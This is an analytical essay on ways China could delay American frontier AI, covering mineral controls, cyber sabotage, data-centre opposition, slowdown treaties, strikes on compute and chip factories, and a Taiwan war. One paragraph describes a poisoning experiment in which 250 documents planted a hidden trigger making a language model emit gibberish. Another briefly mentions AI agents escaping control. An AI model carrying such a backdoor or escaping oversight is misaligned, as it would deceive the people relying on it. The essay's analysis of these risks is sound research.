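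The lag formula given earlier provides a rough estimate of how long a chip shortage would delay American AI. American effective compute grows about 15-fold a year in that formula, so losing 10% of compute delays the frontier by ln(1/0.9) / ln 15 = 0.04 years, or two weeks. Losing half delays it by three months. If American companies got no new chips for six months, they would lose only about three and a half months, because their algorithms would still improve. The real delays would probably be longer, because the companies would also run fewer experiments.

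### Minerals and components

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, and in October it extended the controls to more rare earths, certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology.

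The October rules came closest to targeting AI. They provided for case-by-case review of rare earths meant for advanced logic and memory chips, or for AI with potential military uses. They also covered some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. This matters because a ban on shipments to the United States would not affect the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that make most of the advanced processors and memory in American data centres.

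Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff. After he met Xi in South Korea at the end of October 2025, China paused both the October rules and its ban on critical mineral exports to the United States for a year, but kept the April licensing requirements. It has since extended both pauses by two months, to 10 January 2027 for the October rules, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, and to 27 January for the ban, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users has stayed in force throughout.

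| Material | Main uses in AI hardware and chip factories | Chinese control in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Lasers for optical links, efficient power supplies | Licence required; US ban suspended |
| Germanium | Optical fibre | Licence required; US ban suspended |
| Antimony | Flame retardants, lead-acid backup batteries | Licence required; US ban suspended |
| Superhard materials | Cutting and grinding wafers | US ban suspended |
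| Graphite | Lithium backup batteries | Licence required; stricter US checks suspended |
| Rare earths | Magnets in hard drives and fans, polishing and protective coatings in chip factories | Licence required for seven; wider rules suspended |

AI companies need only small amounts of materials such as gallium, germanium and antimony, and can outbid almost anyone for them. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about 0.01% of its output. Buyers can also get around bans. Reuters reported that in the five months from December 2024, American buyers imported more antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico than in nearly the whole of the previous three years. Much of it was probably Chinese.

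A shortage of a cheap part can stop production of an expensive product. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May 2025 because it ran short of rare-earth magnets. Chip factories could have similar trouble with yttrium, which protects the inside of their etching machines and is one of the seven rare earths that China exports only under licence. Makers of gas turbines, which power some data centres, also use yttrium to coat blades.

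New rare-earth suppliers take years to appear. The International Energy Agency put China's share of rare-earth refining at 91% in 2024, and of the strongest magnets at 94%. Trump said in November that the United States would catch up within ten months, which Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) reasonably calls overly optimistic. Japan was getting about 90% of its rare earths from China when China cut it off in 2010, and more than a decade of investment in other sources brought that down to about 60%. MP Materials, the main American producer, plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028 with Pentagon money.

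China could act more directly by withholding finished components. Innolight, a Chinese company, is among the largest makers of the optical modules that link chips in American clusters. Withholding these modules would disrupt construction until American and other Asian manufacturers expanded production, but Innolight, one of China's most successful exporters, would lose its best customers. None of the controls described above covers these modules.

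If China enforced the October rules strictly and American companies lost a fifth of their compute as a result, the formula gives a delay of about one month. A longer delay would require the rules to stop production at the factories in Taiwan and South Korea. The Taiwanese and South Korean governments would then have strong reasons to side with Washington, and Chinese companies that rely on imported memory and chipmaking equipment would also suffer.

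China's mineral controls have worked better as leverage in negotiations. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that Nvidia could resume selling its H20 chip to China as part of a deal over magnets. That November, Washington suspended for a year a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. Both concessions helped China follow the frontier. Restricting minerals for long would use up this leverage, because high prices and fear of another ban lead companies to open mines and refineries elsewhere.

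But this leverage has limits. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued the rule on rented chips, and eight days later China extended its suspension of the mineral ban anyway. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a Chinese trade researcher called the extension a sign of goodwill and flexibility. Beijing may also be saving the threat for the tariff talks. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January.

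### Sabotage by software

Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction describe a ladder of escalation that starts with cyberattacks. The best evidence of what such attacks can do to a protected technical project comes from Stuxnet, a computer worm that most reporting attributes to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010 by changing their speed while the plant's operators saw normal readings.

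The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Estimates of the delay vary far more. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, but they were judging their own side's operation. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka used international inspectors' figures to show that Iran's enrichment capacity had kept growing, and concluded that the attack might even have helped Iran by exposing its weaknesses. A delay of some months seems the safest estimate.

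An AI laboratory would be harder to set back with a cyberattack than Iran's enrichment programme was. Iran had few centrifuges and limited materials for making more, whereas a software attack on a training run usually delays the run but leaves the chips intact. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can restart after a crash. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days but still spent over 90% of its time on useful work.

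Those failures would also help a saboteur hide. A fault that made every experiment slightly misleading might waste months before anyone found it, and researchers would first suspect their own code. Such sabotage, the closest equivalent to Stuxnet, would require detailed knowledge of the laboratory's systems and lasting access to them. A government with that access could steal the laboratory's models instead.

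Sabotaging the leading American laboratory would delay American AI only until its closest American rival caught up. If sabotage set it back six months and the rival were two months behind, the rival would take the lead and the frontier would slip by two months. To delay American AI by half a year, China would have to do similar damage to three or more companies at nearly the same time, before the first victim warned the rest.

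Cyberweapons also lose value when the victim finds them. Stuxnet relied on four flaws in Windows that Microsoft didn't know about. After a Belarusian security company discovered the worm in June 2010, Microsoft fixed the flaws, and anyone could study the code. In *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014), Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev analyse when a government should use such a weapon and when it should wait. The answer depends on how likely the weapon is to remain usable if the government uses it, how likely if it doesn't, and how much is at stake now compared with later.

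Suppose China has access to an American power network that would be worth 100 in a war over Taiwan. The access has an 80% chance of surviving until then if China leaves it alone, but only a 20% chance if China uses it now. Using it now would reduce its expected value in the war from 80 to 20, so the resulting delay to American AI would have to be worth more than 60. If defenders were likely to find the access soon anyway, so that its chance of surviving unused was only 30%, the threshold would fall to 10. AI models that are good at finding software flaws may therefore tempt governments to use their cyberweapons sooner.

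American agencies say that China has such access. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. Because the targets had little intelligence value, the agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war. China denies involvement and has accused American agencies of inventing the story. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

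China could use its access to the American power grid to cut electricity to data centres. But many have backup generators or their own power plants, and a blackout large enough to slow AI development would also hit hospitals and homes. Washington would treat that as an attack on the country, whatever Beijing's purpose was. Causing a blackout would also reveal China's access, which it seems to be keeping for a war.

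Mahmood expects China to sabotage American models directly, for instance by tampering with training data. He cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents planted a simple hidden behaviour in a model with 13 billion weights, making it produce gibberish when given a certain phrase. The researchers were attacking their own model. The experiment shows that poisoning takes little effort, but it is weak evidence that poisoning would slow a laboratory's research. Mahmood gives no example of China sabotaging an American laboratory.

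### Opposition to data centres

Many Americans don't want a data centre near them. In the November midterm elections, voters of both parties showed they opposed unlimited construction, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Some supporters of rapid construction allege that China encourages this opposition. China would have a motive, since every cancelled site leaves American companies with less compute.

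China has tried something similar before. In 2022 the security company Mandiant reported that a pro-Chinese network called Dragonbridge had used fake accounts to pose as Texans worried about pollution from a planned rare-earth plant. The Australian company Lynas was building the plant with Pentagon money to reduce American dependence on China. Mandiant found that the posts attracted little genuine interest.

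The Texas campaign makes the allegation about data centres plausible, but it isn't evidence for it. To show that China was behind a particular protest, investigators would have to trace Chinese money or instructions to the organisers. To show that China's involvement mattered, they would also need evidence that the protest would have been weaker without it. Chinese accounts reposting a local complaint would prove neither. Developers also have an interest in the allegation, because it turns a dispute about noise or water into one about loyalty.

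Americans have plenty of domestic reasons to oppose data centres. PJM runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 states, mostly in the east. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of securing power supplies for 2025–26 to demand from data centres, and customers pay much of that through their bills. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue after residents objected to its use of water and power. The developer redesigned it to use less water and went ahead outside the city limits.

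Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $18 billion worth of data centres that local opposition helped block between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $46 billion that it helped delay. American companies were by then investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and many projects moved elsewhere, as in Tucson. If opposition eventually reduced American compute by 10%, and China were responsible for a tenth of that, China's contribution would delay the frontier by less than two days.

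A national ban on new data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders called for in December 2025, would delay the frontier by about seven months if it stopped the growth of American compute for a year. Companies could avoid such a ban by building abroad, but Trump has said he won't allow that. His position would make successful opposition to data centres in the United States more damaging, and so give China more reason to encourage it.

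Fake accounts opposing American data centres cost very little. But proof of Chinese involvement would discredit the genuine opponents and help the developers, so Chinese officials may well conclude that the campaign would do better without their help.

### Slowing down by agreement

In principle, a mutual slowdown is the way to slow a rival that would require China to sacrifice the least, because China would risk no retaliation and use up no leverage. It would have to limit its own AI projects, but a country that doesn't expect to lead gives up less by stopping than the leader does. Washington would therefore need its own reason to agree, most likely fear of losing control of the technology. Rendall and colleagues make that case and want the United States to put AI safety ahead of winning.

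If the two countries agreed to limit compute, Beijing would want the same absolute limit for both, while Washington would want each country to freeze its stock of chips. A freeze would preserve the United States' fivefold advantage. Only algorithms would then improve, and China's lag would grow from seven months to ln 5 / ln 3 ≈ 1.5 years. The gap in ability would be no larger, but China would take longer to cover it because both countries would be moving more slowly. An equal limit would remove the American advantage in chips, and China would lag only by the time that new methods took to reach it.

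Each government would have to check how many advanced chips the other had, where they were, and whether they were training new models or serving customers. It would also need to know about chips rented abroad and about secret sites. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips keep occasional records of the weights they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of the run. This would help only with declared chips.

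A hidden site wouldn't have to be very large. If a treaty banned training runs as big as the hypothetical one described at the beginning, a secret cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish one in about four months, using roughly 14 megawatts of electricity, including cooling. The largest AI sites use hundreds of megawatts. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, 1,100 chips could do the same work two years later. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, or the treaty would have to limit research on algorithms, which is far harder to observe than buildings full of chips.

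The two governments have not begun to negotiate anything like this. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that when Xi visited the White House later that month, they announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The White House gave no starting date and didn't define which incidents would count, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

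Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested the talks could cover both AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Neither government mentioned a slowdown.

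Even the incident channel needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably hire technical staff. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for either side to accept limits.

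Before the next exchange, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Trump also announced, without giving details, that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, although in September he had been reluctant to add any.

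The Chinese account of the meeting is more cautious. It includes a commitment to keep AI under human control but doesn't mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would apply the new understanding or check the other's compliance.

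The Shenzhen meeting produced nothing that would slow either country's AI development. The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. American companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors could eventually help verify a treaty, because someone outside the companies would know what they were training. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, and Beijing would want its own inspectors.

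## What attacks on computing would delay and cost

Military strikes on American computing would delay frontier AI development for longer than mineral controls or ordinary sabotage, but they wouldn't stop it permanently. A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates that large attacks would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. China would have to start a war with a nuclear power to achieve this, and the model's author considers a successful Chinese attack almost infeasible.

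### How the strike model works

The strike model estimates how long an attack would delay a country in reaching an AI milestone, such as superintelligence or an AI better than the best human researchers. It assumes that training such an AI takes a fixed amount of effective compute. The delay is the difference between the estimated dates when the country would reach that amount with and without an attack.

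The forecast of how many AI chips the world will have comes from Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Epoch AI's databases show roughly how those chips are divided between the two countries and how many are in the largest clusters. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress comes from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. That rate depends partly on compute, because researchers need chips for experiments and, later, to run AI systems that do the research.

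China's share of the chips is an uncertain input. The author starts from about 14% of global compute and lowers this to 9% by the time of an attack, expecting the United States to cut off some of China's imports, smuggling and renting. The 14% relies on two estimates from the same newsletter. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every source, including Western clouds, and estimated the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s. A day later, ChinaTalk added up the work that Chinese AI companies do and got 2.8 million, though it admitted to a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it counts only chips they own.

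The choice between these figures affects whether an attack would put China ahead, but makes little difference to how long it would delay the United States. Suppose the United States has 75% of the world's AI compute, China has 9%, and both stocks triple every year. Destroying 90% of the American chips would leave the United States with 7.5% of the original total, slightly less than China. If American construction stayed on schedule, the United States would be ahead again in just over a week. If China had only 5%, the United States would still be ahead immediately after the attack.

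### What different attacks would delay

The author varies the share of chips destroyed, whether the attack also stops chip production, and whether it happens once or continues. The next table uses invented numbers to show why these choices matter. It assumes that a country has 100 units of compute, that this stock would normally triple each year, and that any damage to chip production lasts two years.

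| Attack | Stock on the day | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| 90% of existing chips destroyed | 10 | 210 | 810 |
| 90% of chip production stopped | 100 | 120 | 180 |
| Both | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Both, and 90% of each new delivery destroyed | 10 | 12 | 18 |

A country that loses 90% of its chips in a single attack has 70% of its planned stock a year later and 90% after two years, because new chips soon outnumber the destroyed ones. The strike model therefore shows little delay from a single attack on existing chips, even a very large one. Stopping production removes no chips on the first day, but after two years the country has only a fifth of the chips it expected. In the strike model, the longest delay from attacking production is nearly ten times the longest delay from destroying existing chips.

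Combining the two adds little to the longest possible delay, but the attack stays effective for longer. A country that has just lost its chips suffers more if future deliveries don't arrive. Continuing to destroy new chips as companies install them delays AI the most, but it would require years of fighting.

Destroying most of a country's existing chips would mean hitting a few dozen sites. Stopping production would mean hitting fewer, because the world has only about ten of the most advanced chip and packaging factories. One author estimates that such attacks would cause a delay of one to five years, or at most three years if they came in the last year before superintelligence. The range may be wider. A comment under *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, apparently by the same author, gives a delay of about 7.5 years for an early attack that stops chip production and removes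 90% of the leading laboratory's present and future compute, but only six months if the attack comes when superintelligence has almost finished training.

### Why progress would continue on fewer chips

Strikes on chips don't destroy algorithms. Companies can keep copies of their weights and code anywhere, and researchers keep their knowledge. A country left with a tenth of its chips could train the same model once its algorithms were ten times as efficient. At the threefold annual improvement used earlier, this would take ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years, even if no new chips arrived. If AI systems were doing the research and efficiency grew 30-fold a year, it would take about eight months.

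These figures are too low, because a laboratory with fewer chips also runs fewer experiments. The main calculation in *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* allows for this. It assumes that a laboratory permanently loses nine-tenths of the compute it uses for experiments, automated researchers and training. Getting from one level of ability to the next then takes about six times as long, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown, *N*, works out as

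*N* = (*r* × 10ᵇ)^(1/(1 + *b*)).

Here *r* is the factor by which research effort falls, and *b* measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If *b* is zero, they don't become harder, and progress slows only as much as research effort does. If *b* is large, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten, because a laboratory with fewer chips has to find more improvements to reach the same ability. With *r* = 4 and *b* = 1, for example, the slowdown *N* is the square root of 40, or about 6.3.

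A sixfold slowdown would turn a final stretch of six months into three years. But that slowdown is relative to a laboratory whose compute stays constant, and it lasts only while the damaged laboratory is short of chips. If the country could rebuild, a single attack wouldn't prolong the shortage for long.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to deterrence, also concludes that attacks could slow AI but probably not stop it permanently. As chips and algorithms improve and developers learn to spread training across many sites, a project will eventually be able to surpass today's frontier models without a large data centre. An attacker would then have far more sites to find and attack.

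### Giving the remaining chips to one laboratory

A government under attack could also reassign the chips it still had. In the strike model, it can give the leading laboratory nine-tenths of those chips and nine-tenths of all new ones. The laboratory then stops serving customers, which is assumed to have taken 37% of its compute, and uses all its compute for research and training.

A government could offset much of the damage an attack does to AI research by giving most of the surviving compute to its leading laboratory. Suppose that laboratory has 20 of the country's 100 units of compute, of which 12.6 are left for research and training after it serves its customers. If an attack destroys 90 of the 100 units and the government gives the laboratory nine of the remaining ten for research and training, its compute for that work falls by less than a third.

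If the attack had only stopped chip production, the laboratory would receive 90 units and have seven times as much research compute as before. A blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI could therefore speed up the leading American laboratory, at least for a while.

Such a transfer would be harder in practice than in the model, where it can happen within the month of the attack. Google's chips and Nvidia's need different software, and many small clusters scattered around a country can't easily do the work of one big one. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces would lose services they relied on. A wartime government might accept these problems, but the transfer would probably take months.

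### Early attacks and late evidence

An attack delays AI most if it comes early, when a rival has few chips and depends on future production. By the time the rival is close to superintelligence, it already owns most of the chips it needs, and its AI systems may be improving algorithms quickly. If the decisive training run needed three more months on existing chips, stopping chip production would hardly delay it.

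But evidence that might persuade a government to attack arrives late, so Beijing would face the dilemma described earlier. By the time its leaders were convinced of the danger, an attack would gain them much less time.

China would also have to use the time well. If it spent the time building its own superintelligence, the United States would be doing the same with more money, better protection and a reason for revenge. If it wanted to negotiate limits, it would be asking a country it had just bombed to trust it. The strike model's author therefore considers time gained by force less valuable than the same amount of time gained in peace.

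### Would the United States rebuild at full speed?

The strike model's most important assumption is that the country under attack spends whatever it takes to keep to its original schedule. The author concedes that investors and insurers might not want to pay for billion-dollar buildings that an enemy could destroy again. The government would then have to pay, and it might not.

Iranian attacks in the Persian Gulf in 2026 provide some evidence of how strikes on data centres disrupt computing. At the start of March, Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes structural damage, power failures and harm from the water used to fight fires. The disruption was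 local, unlike in some of Amazon's past software failures, and the company told customers to move their work to other regions.

More than six months later, a site in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had given no date for finishing repairs, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease for a huge complex in the Emirates that it had agreed before the war to use. Emirati officials have suggested putting data centres underground or protecting them with anti-drone systems, both of which would add to the cost.

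The Gulf attacks suggest that the strike model is too optimistic about rebuilding. But Amazon could send its customers elsewhere and had no urgent reason to restore sites within reach of Iranian drones. The American government would have much stronger reason to rebuild the country's main AI projects. It would also face a much larger bill. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of AI data centres at no less than $50 billion per gigawatt, so replacing ten gigawatts would cost at least $500 billion.

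Growth may also slow without any attack. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. On current trends OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. Slower growth makes a strike more effective. If the stock in the table doubled each year instead of tripling, a country that lost 90% of its chips would still be missing 45% of its planned stock a year later, rather than 30%.

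The earlier estimate of a seven-month delay for each year without new compute holds only if algorithms keep improving at the usual rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) disputes this, assuming instead that growth in compute drives algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. In one projection, AI reliably completes month-long tasks seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend would suggest, solely because OpenAI's spending on compute grows more slowly than before.

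If that is right, an attack that permanently slowed construction could delay AI by much more than five years. The evidence for the assumption is thin, because the experimental test covers only two older families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The assumption also rules out AI systems speeding up research by themselves, which is what China would fear most. China would therefore have less reason to attack if the assumption held, even though an attack would then gain it the most time.

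The strike model may also overstate the delay, because it assumes that the attack destroys as much as planned. But it covers only computing and leaves out damage to power supplies and the loss of skilled staff, either of which would lengthen the delay. One to five years is a reasonable working range, but the delay from a real attack could easily fall outside it.

### Losing Taiwan's chips

Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in factories owned by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which produces Nvidia's processors. A war over the island could stop this production even if neither side was thinking about AI.

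American companies would keep the chips they already had but would get few new ones. TSMC now makes some AI chips in Arizona, but Mickle reported in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* (*New York Times*, February 2026) that those chips still went to Taiwan for packaging, which joins them to other chips. The United States plans to spend $200 billion on chip factories by 2030 but would still have only about a tenth of the world's production.

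The damage would go well beyond AI. Mickle describes a confidential study that McKinsey did for American chipmakers in 2022. It estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American economic output by 11% and Chinese output by 16%, and that many large American technology companies could keep operating for several months on the chips they had.

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a full war, in which China invades Taiwan and the United States intervenes, would reduce output by 40% in Taiwan, 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. The world would lose $10.6 trillion in the first year. This is oddly less than the estimated harm from losing chips alone, which shows how uncertain such figures are. But in both studies, China loses more than the United States.

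China would also lose much of its own AI hardware supply. TSMC makes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent abroad, so all three sources would run out. Huawei has depended on Taiwan too. In 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that Huawei had used front companies to obtain more than two million pieces of silicon from TSMC for its AI chips. China's own factories could keep making chips if they still had enough foreign memory and spare parts.

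Those factories would let China catch up only slowly. Even if the war stopped the American stock of chips from growing while China's grew by 20% a year, China would need almost nine years to close a fivefold gap, and the United States could build much of its own chip industry in that time. China would gain more if it captured TSMC's factories in working order, but Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them unable to operate. The factories need constant supplies and support from companies in Europe, Japan and the United States.

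China might also lose the war. *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines how a failed operation would affect China's economy, armed forces, social stability and foreign relations. In its major-war scenario, as the research firm Rhodium Group summarises it, Chinese forces withdraw from the main island after several months and about 100,000 losses. These numbers are assumptions for the analysis, not forecasts. Bonnie Glaser, who introduces the report, cautions that Xi might go ahead despite such consequences if he thought Taiwan was about to separate permanently.

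Going to war for the sake of AI makes little sense for China, given how much it would lose. Bloomberg rated the likelihood of war as low and of a blockade as very low. If China did go to war over Taiwan for other reasons, the delay to American AI could be one of the larger effects. The delay would be greatest if war came in the next few years, before the United States has many more chips and more factories at home.

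### What an attack would cost China

Attacking the American mainland directly would be harder for China than attacking the Chinese mainland would be for the United States. The United States has far more computing sites to hit, and China's armed forces are much less able to operate far from home. The United States could also respond in kind. If both countries lost 90% of their AI chips, the ratio between their stocks would stay the same, but American companies could order replacements from Nvidia, while China would have only its own limited production.

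Nuclear war is the worst danger. China is not known to have conventionally armed missiles that can reach the continental United States, though the Pentagon has said it may be exploring them. American officers who saw Chinese missiles approaching would have minutes to judge whether the warheads were nuclear, and they couldn't tell by looking. Even if Washington recognised the attack as conventional, it might decide that losing its main AI projects justified a much harsher response. A high-altitude nuclear explosion could set American AI back by years, as Delaney notes, but it would start the nuclear war China presumably hoped to avoid.

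China would also lose most of its trade with the United States. By its own customs figures, it exported about $525 billion in goods there in 2024. Other countries would probably join the sanctions, particularly if the attack killed civilians. In Bloomberg's war scenario, the revenue of COSCO, China's state shipping company, falls by about two-thirds, according to Asia Business Daily. A strike on data centres might disrupt shipping less than an invasion of Taiwan would, unless the United States responded with a blockade.

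An attack would also change American AI development. Private companies now lead it, sell access to most of their models and argue publicly about whether to slow down. According to Defense.info, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy already treats computing as necessary for fighting wars and calls for more of it "from datacenters to the edge". After an attack, the government would probably move the best projects to protected sites, restrict access to their models and tell the laboratories to concentrate on weapons and defence.

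*Against racing to AGI* predicts that security will become so strict under such conditions that covert sabotage may no longer be possible. China would then know less about a more hostile American programme, which would raise *q* in the decision rule given earlier.

### What preventive action on nuclear programmes achieved

Governments have faced similar choices over nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China could test a bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy was alarmed enough to have his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet Union would take action against China or accept American action, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wasn't interested.

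Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against a strike on China's nuclear sites. He thought a small arsenal would not make China much more willing to attack its neighbours, because the United States would still be vastly stronger. He also argued that a strike would delay China by perhaps four or five years at best, and that American intelligence might not know about every site. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, which suggests that a strike might have missed an important site.

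The United States didn't attack China's nuclear program, so it didn't delay it. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and built additional nuclear plants deep inland, partly because it feared an attack from the United States or the Soviet Union. But the disaster that Kennedy feared didn't happen, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. American leaders had overestimated how dangerous a nuclear China would be. Chinese leaders could make the same mistake about American AI, although a few early atomic bombs never threatened to give China power over everyone else.

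On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad, and Iraq never rebuilt it. If Iraq had planned to make plutonium there, the raid ended that plan. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that French technicians and international inspectors would have made doing so hard to hide. Before the raid, Iraq's leaders had not fully committed to building a bomb.

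The raid alone may have made an Iraqi bomb more likely. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Its staff grew from about 400 people to 7,000, according to figures cited by the political scientist Dan Reiter. Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when the Gulf War began in 1991, but by then it was probably within a few years of one. It took Iraq's defeat in that war and years of inspections to dismantle the programme and prevent a bomb.

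Iran is the most recent case. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of the main sites nine days later. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at only a few months. The Pentagon soon estimated one to two years, while Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran might be enriching uranium again within months. The Pentagon's estimate deserves some caution because it was judging its own operation.

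Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Afterwards, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer confirm where that uranium was. About eight months later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. They had several aims in the second war, but they plainly didn't think the first had solved the problem. Iran retaliated partly by hitting the American data centres in the Gulf. It is too early to say how much the second war delayed the nuclear programme.

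An AI programme would probably recover faster than these nuclear programmes did, because it can buy replacement chips from an industry that produces more every year, whereas uranium and plutonium take years to make. It would also be easier to hide once it no longer needed the largest data centres. But a delay of one or two years could matter more in AI, where the leader is only months ahead.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1981, and neither did Iran in 2025, so Israel and the United States could attack without risking nuclear retaliation. No country is known to have carried out a major preventive strike on the weapons programme of a nuclear-armed rival. The United States considered striking China's nuclear programme in 1964, before China had a bomb, but decided that delaying it by a few years did not justify the danger.

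## How each option changes the others

China can't weigh copying, stealing, bargaining and attacking separately. Copying makes China depend on the American companies it might attack, so an attack would leave it with less to copy. The United States would also change which Chinese options work if it tightened security, withheld models or deliberately slowed down.

### Why a successful follower has little reason to attack

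Under the earlier decision rule, acting is worthwhile only if (*p* − *q*) × *V* exceeds *C* + *F*. A short lag lowers *p*, the chance of American domination, because the United States never has a new capability to itself for long. It also raises *F*, the value of what China would forfeit by acting.

Suppose sabotage would prevent domination in 40% of cases, *V* is 100 and *C* is 7. If China can follow easily, *p* might be 10% and *F* 6, so the benefit is 4 and the total cost is 13. If copying has become difficult, *p* might be 30% and *F* only 1. The benefit rises to 12 and the total cost falls to 8, so sabotage becomes worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Washington could make an attack more attractive without threatening China, by closing off its other ways of keeping up.

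An open attack would cut Chinese laboratories off from much of the American work they learn from. Distillation, for instance, works only while American data centres are running the models being copied. Undetected sabotage would disrupt China's supply of ideas less, but it would still delay the discoveries that China hoped to copy. If it set the next American model back by six months, the Chinese version might also come six months late.

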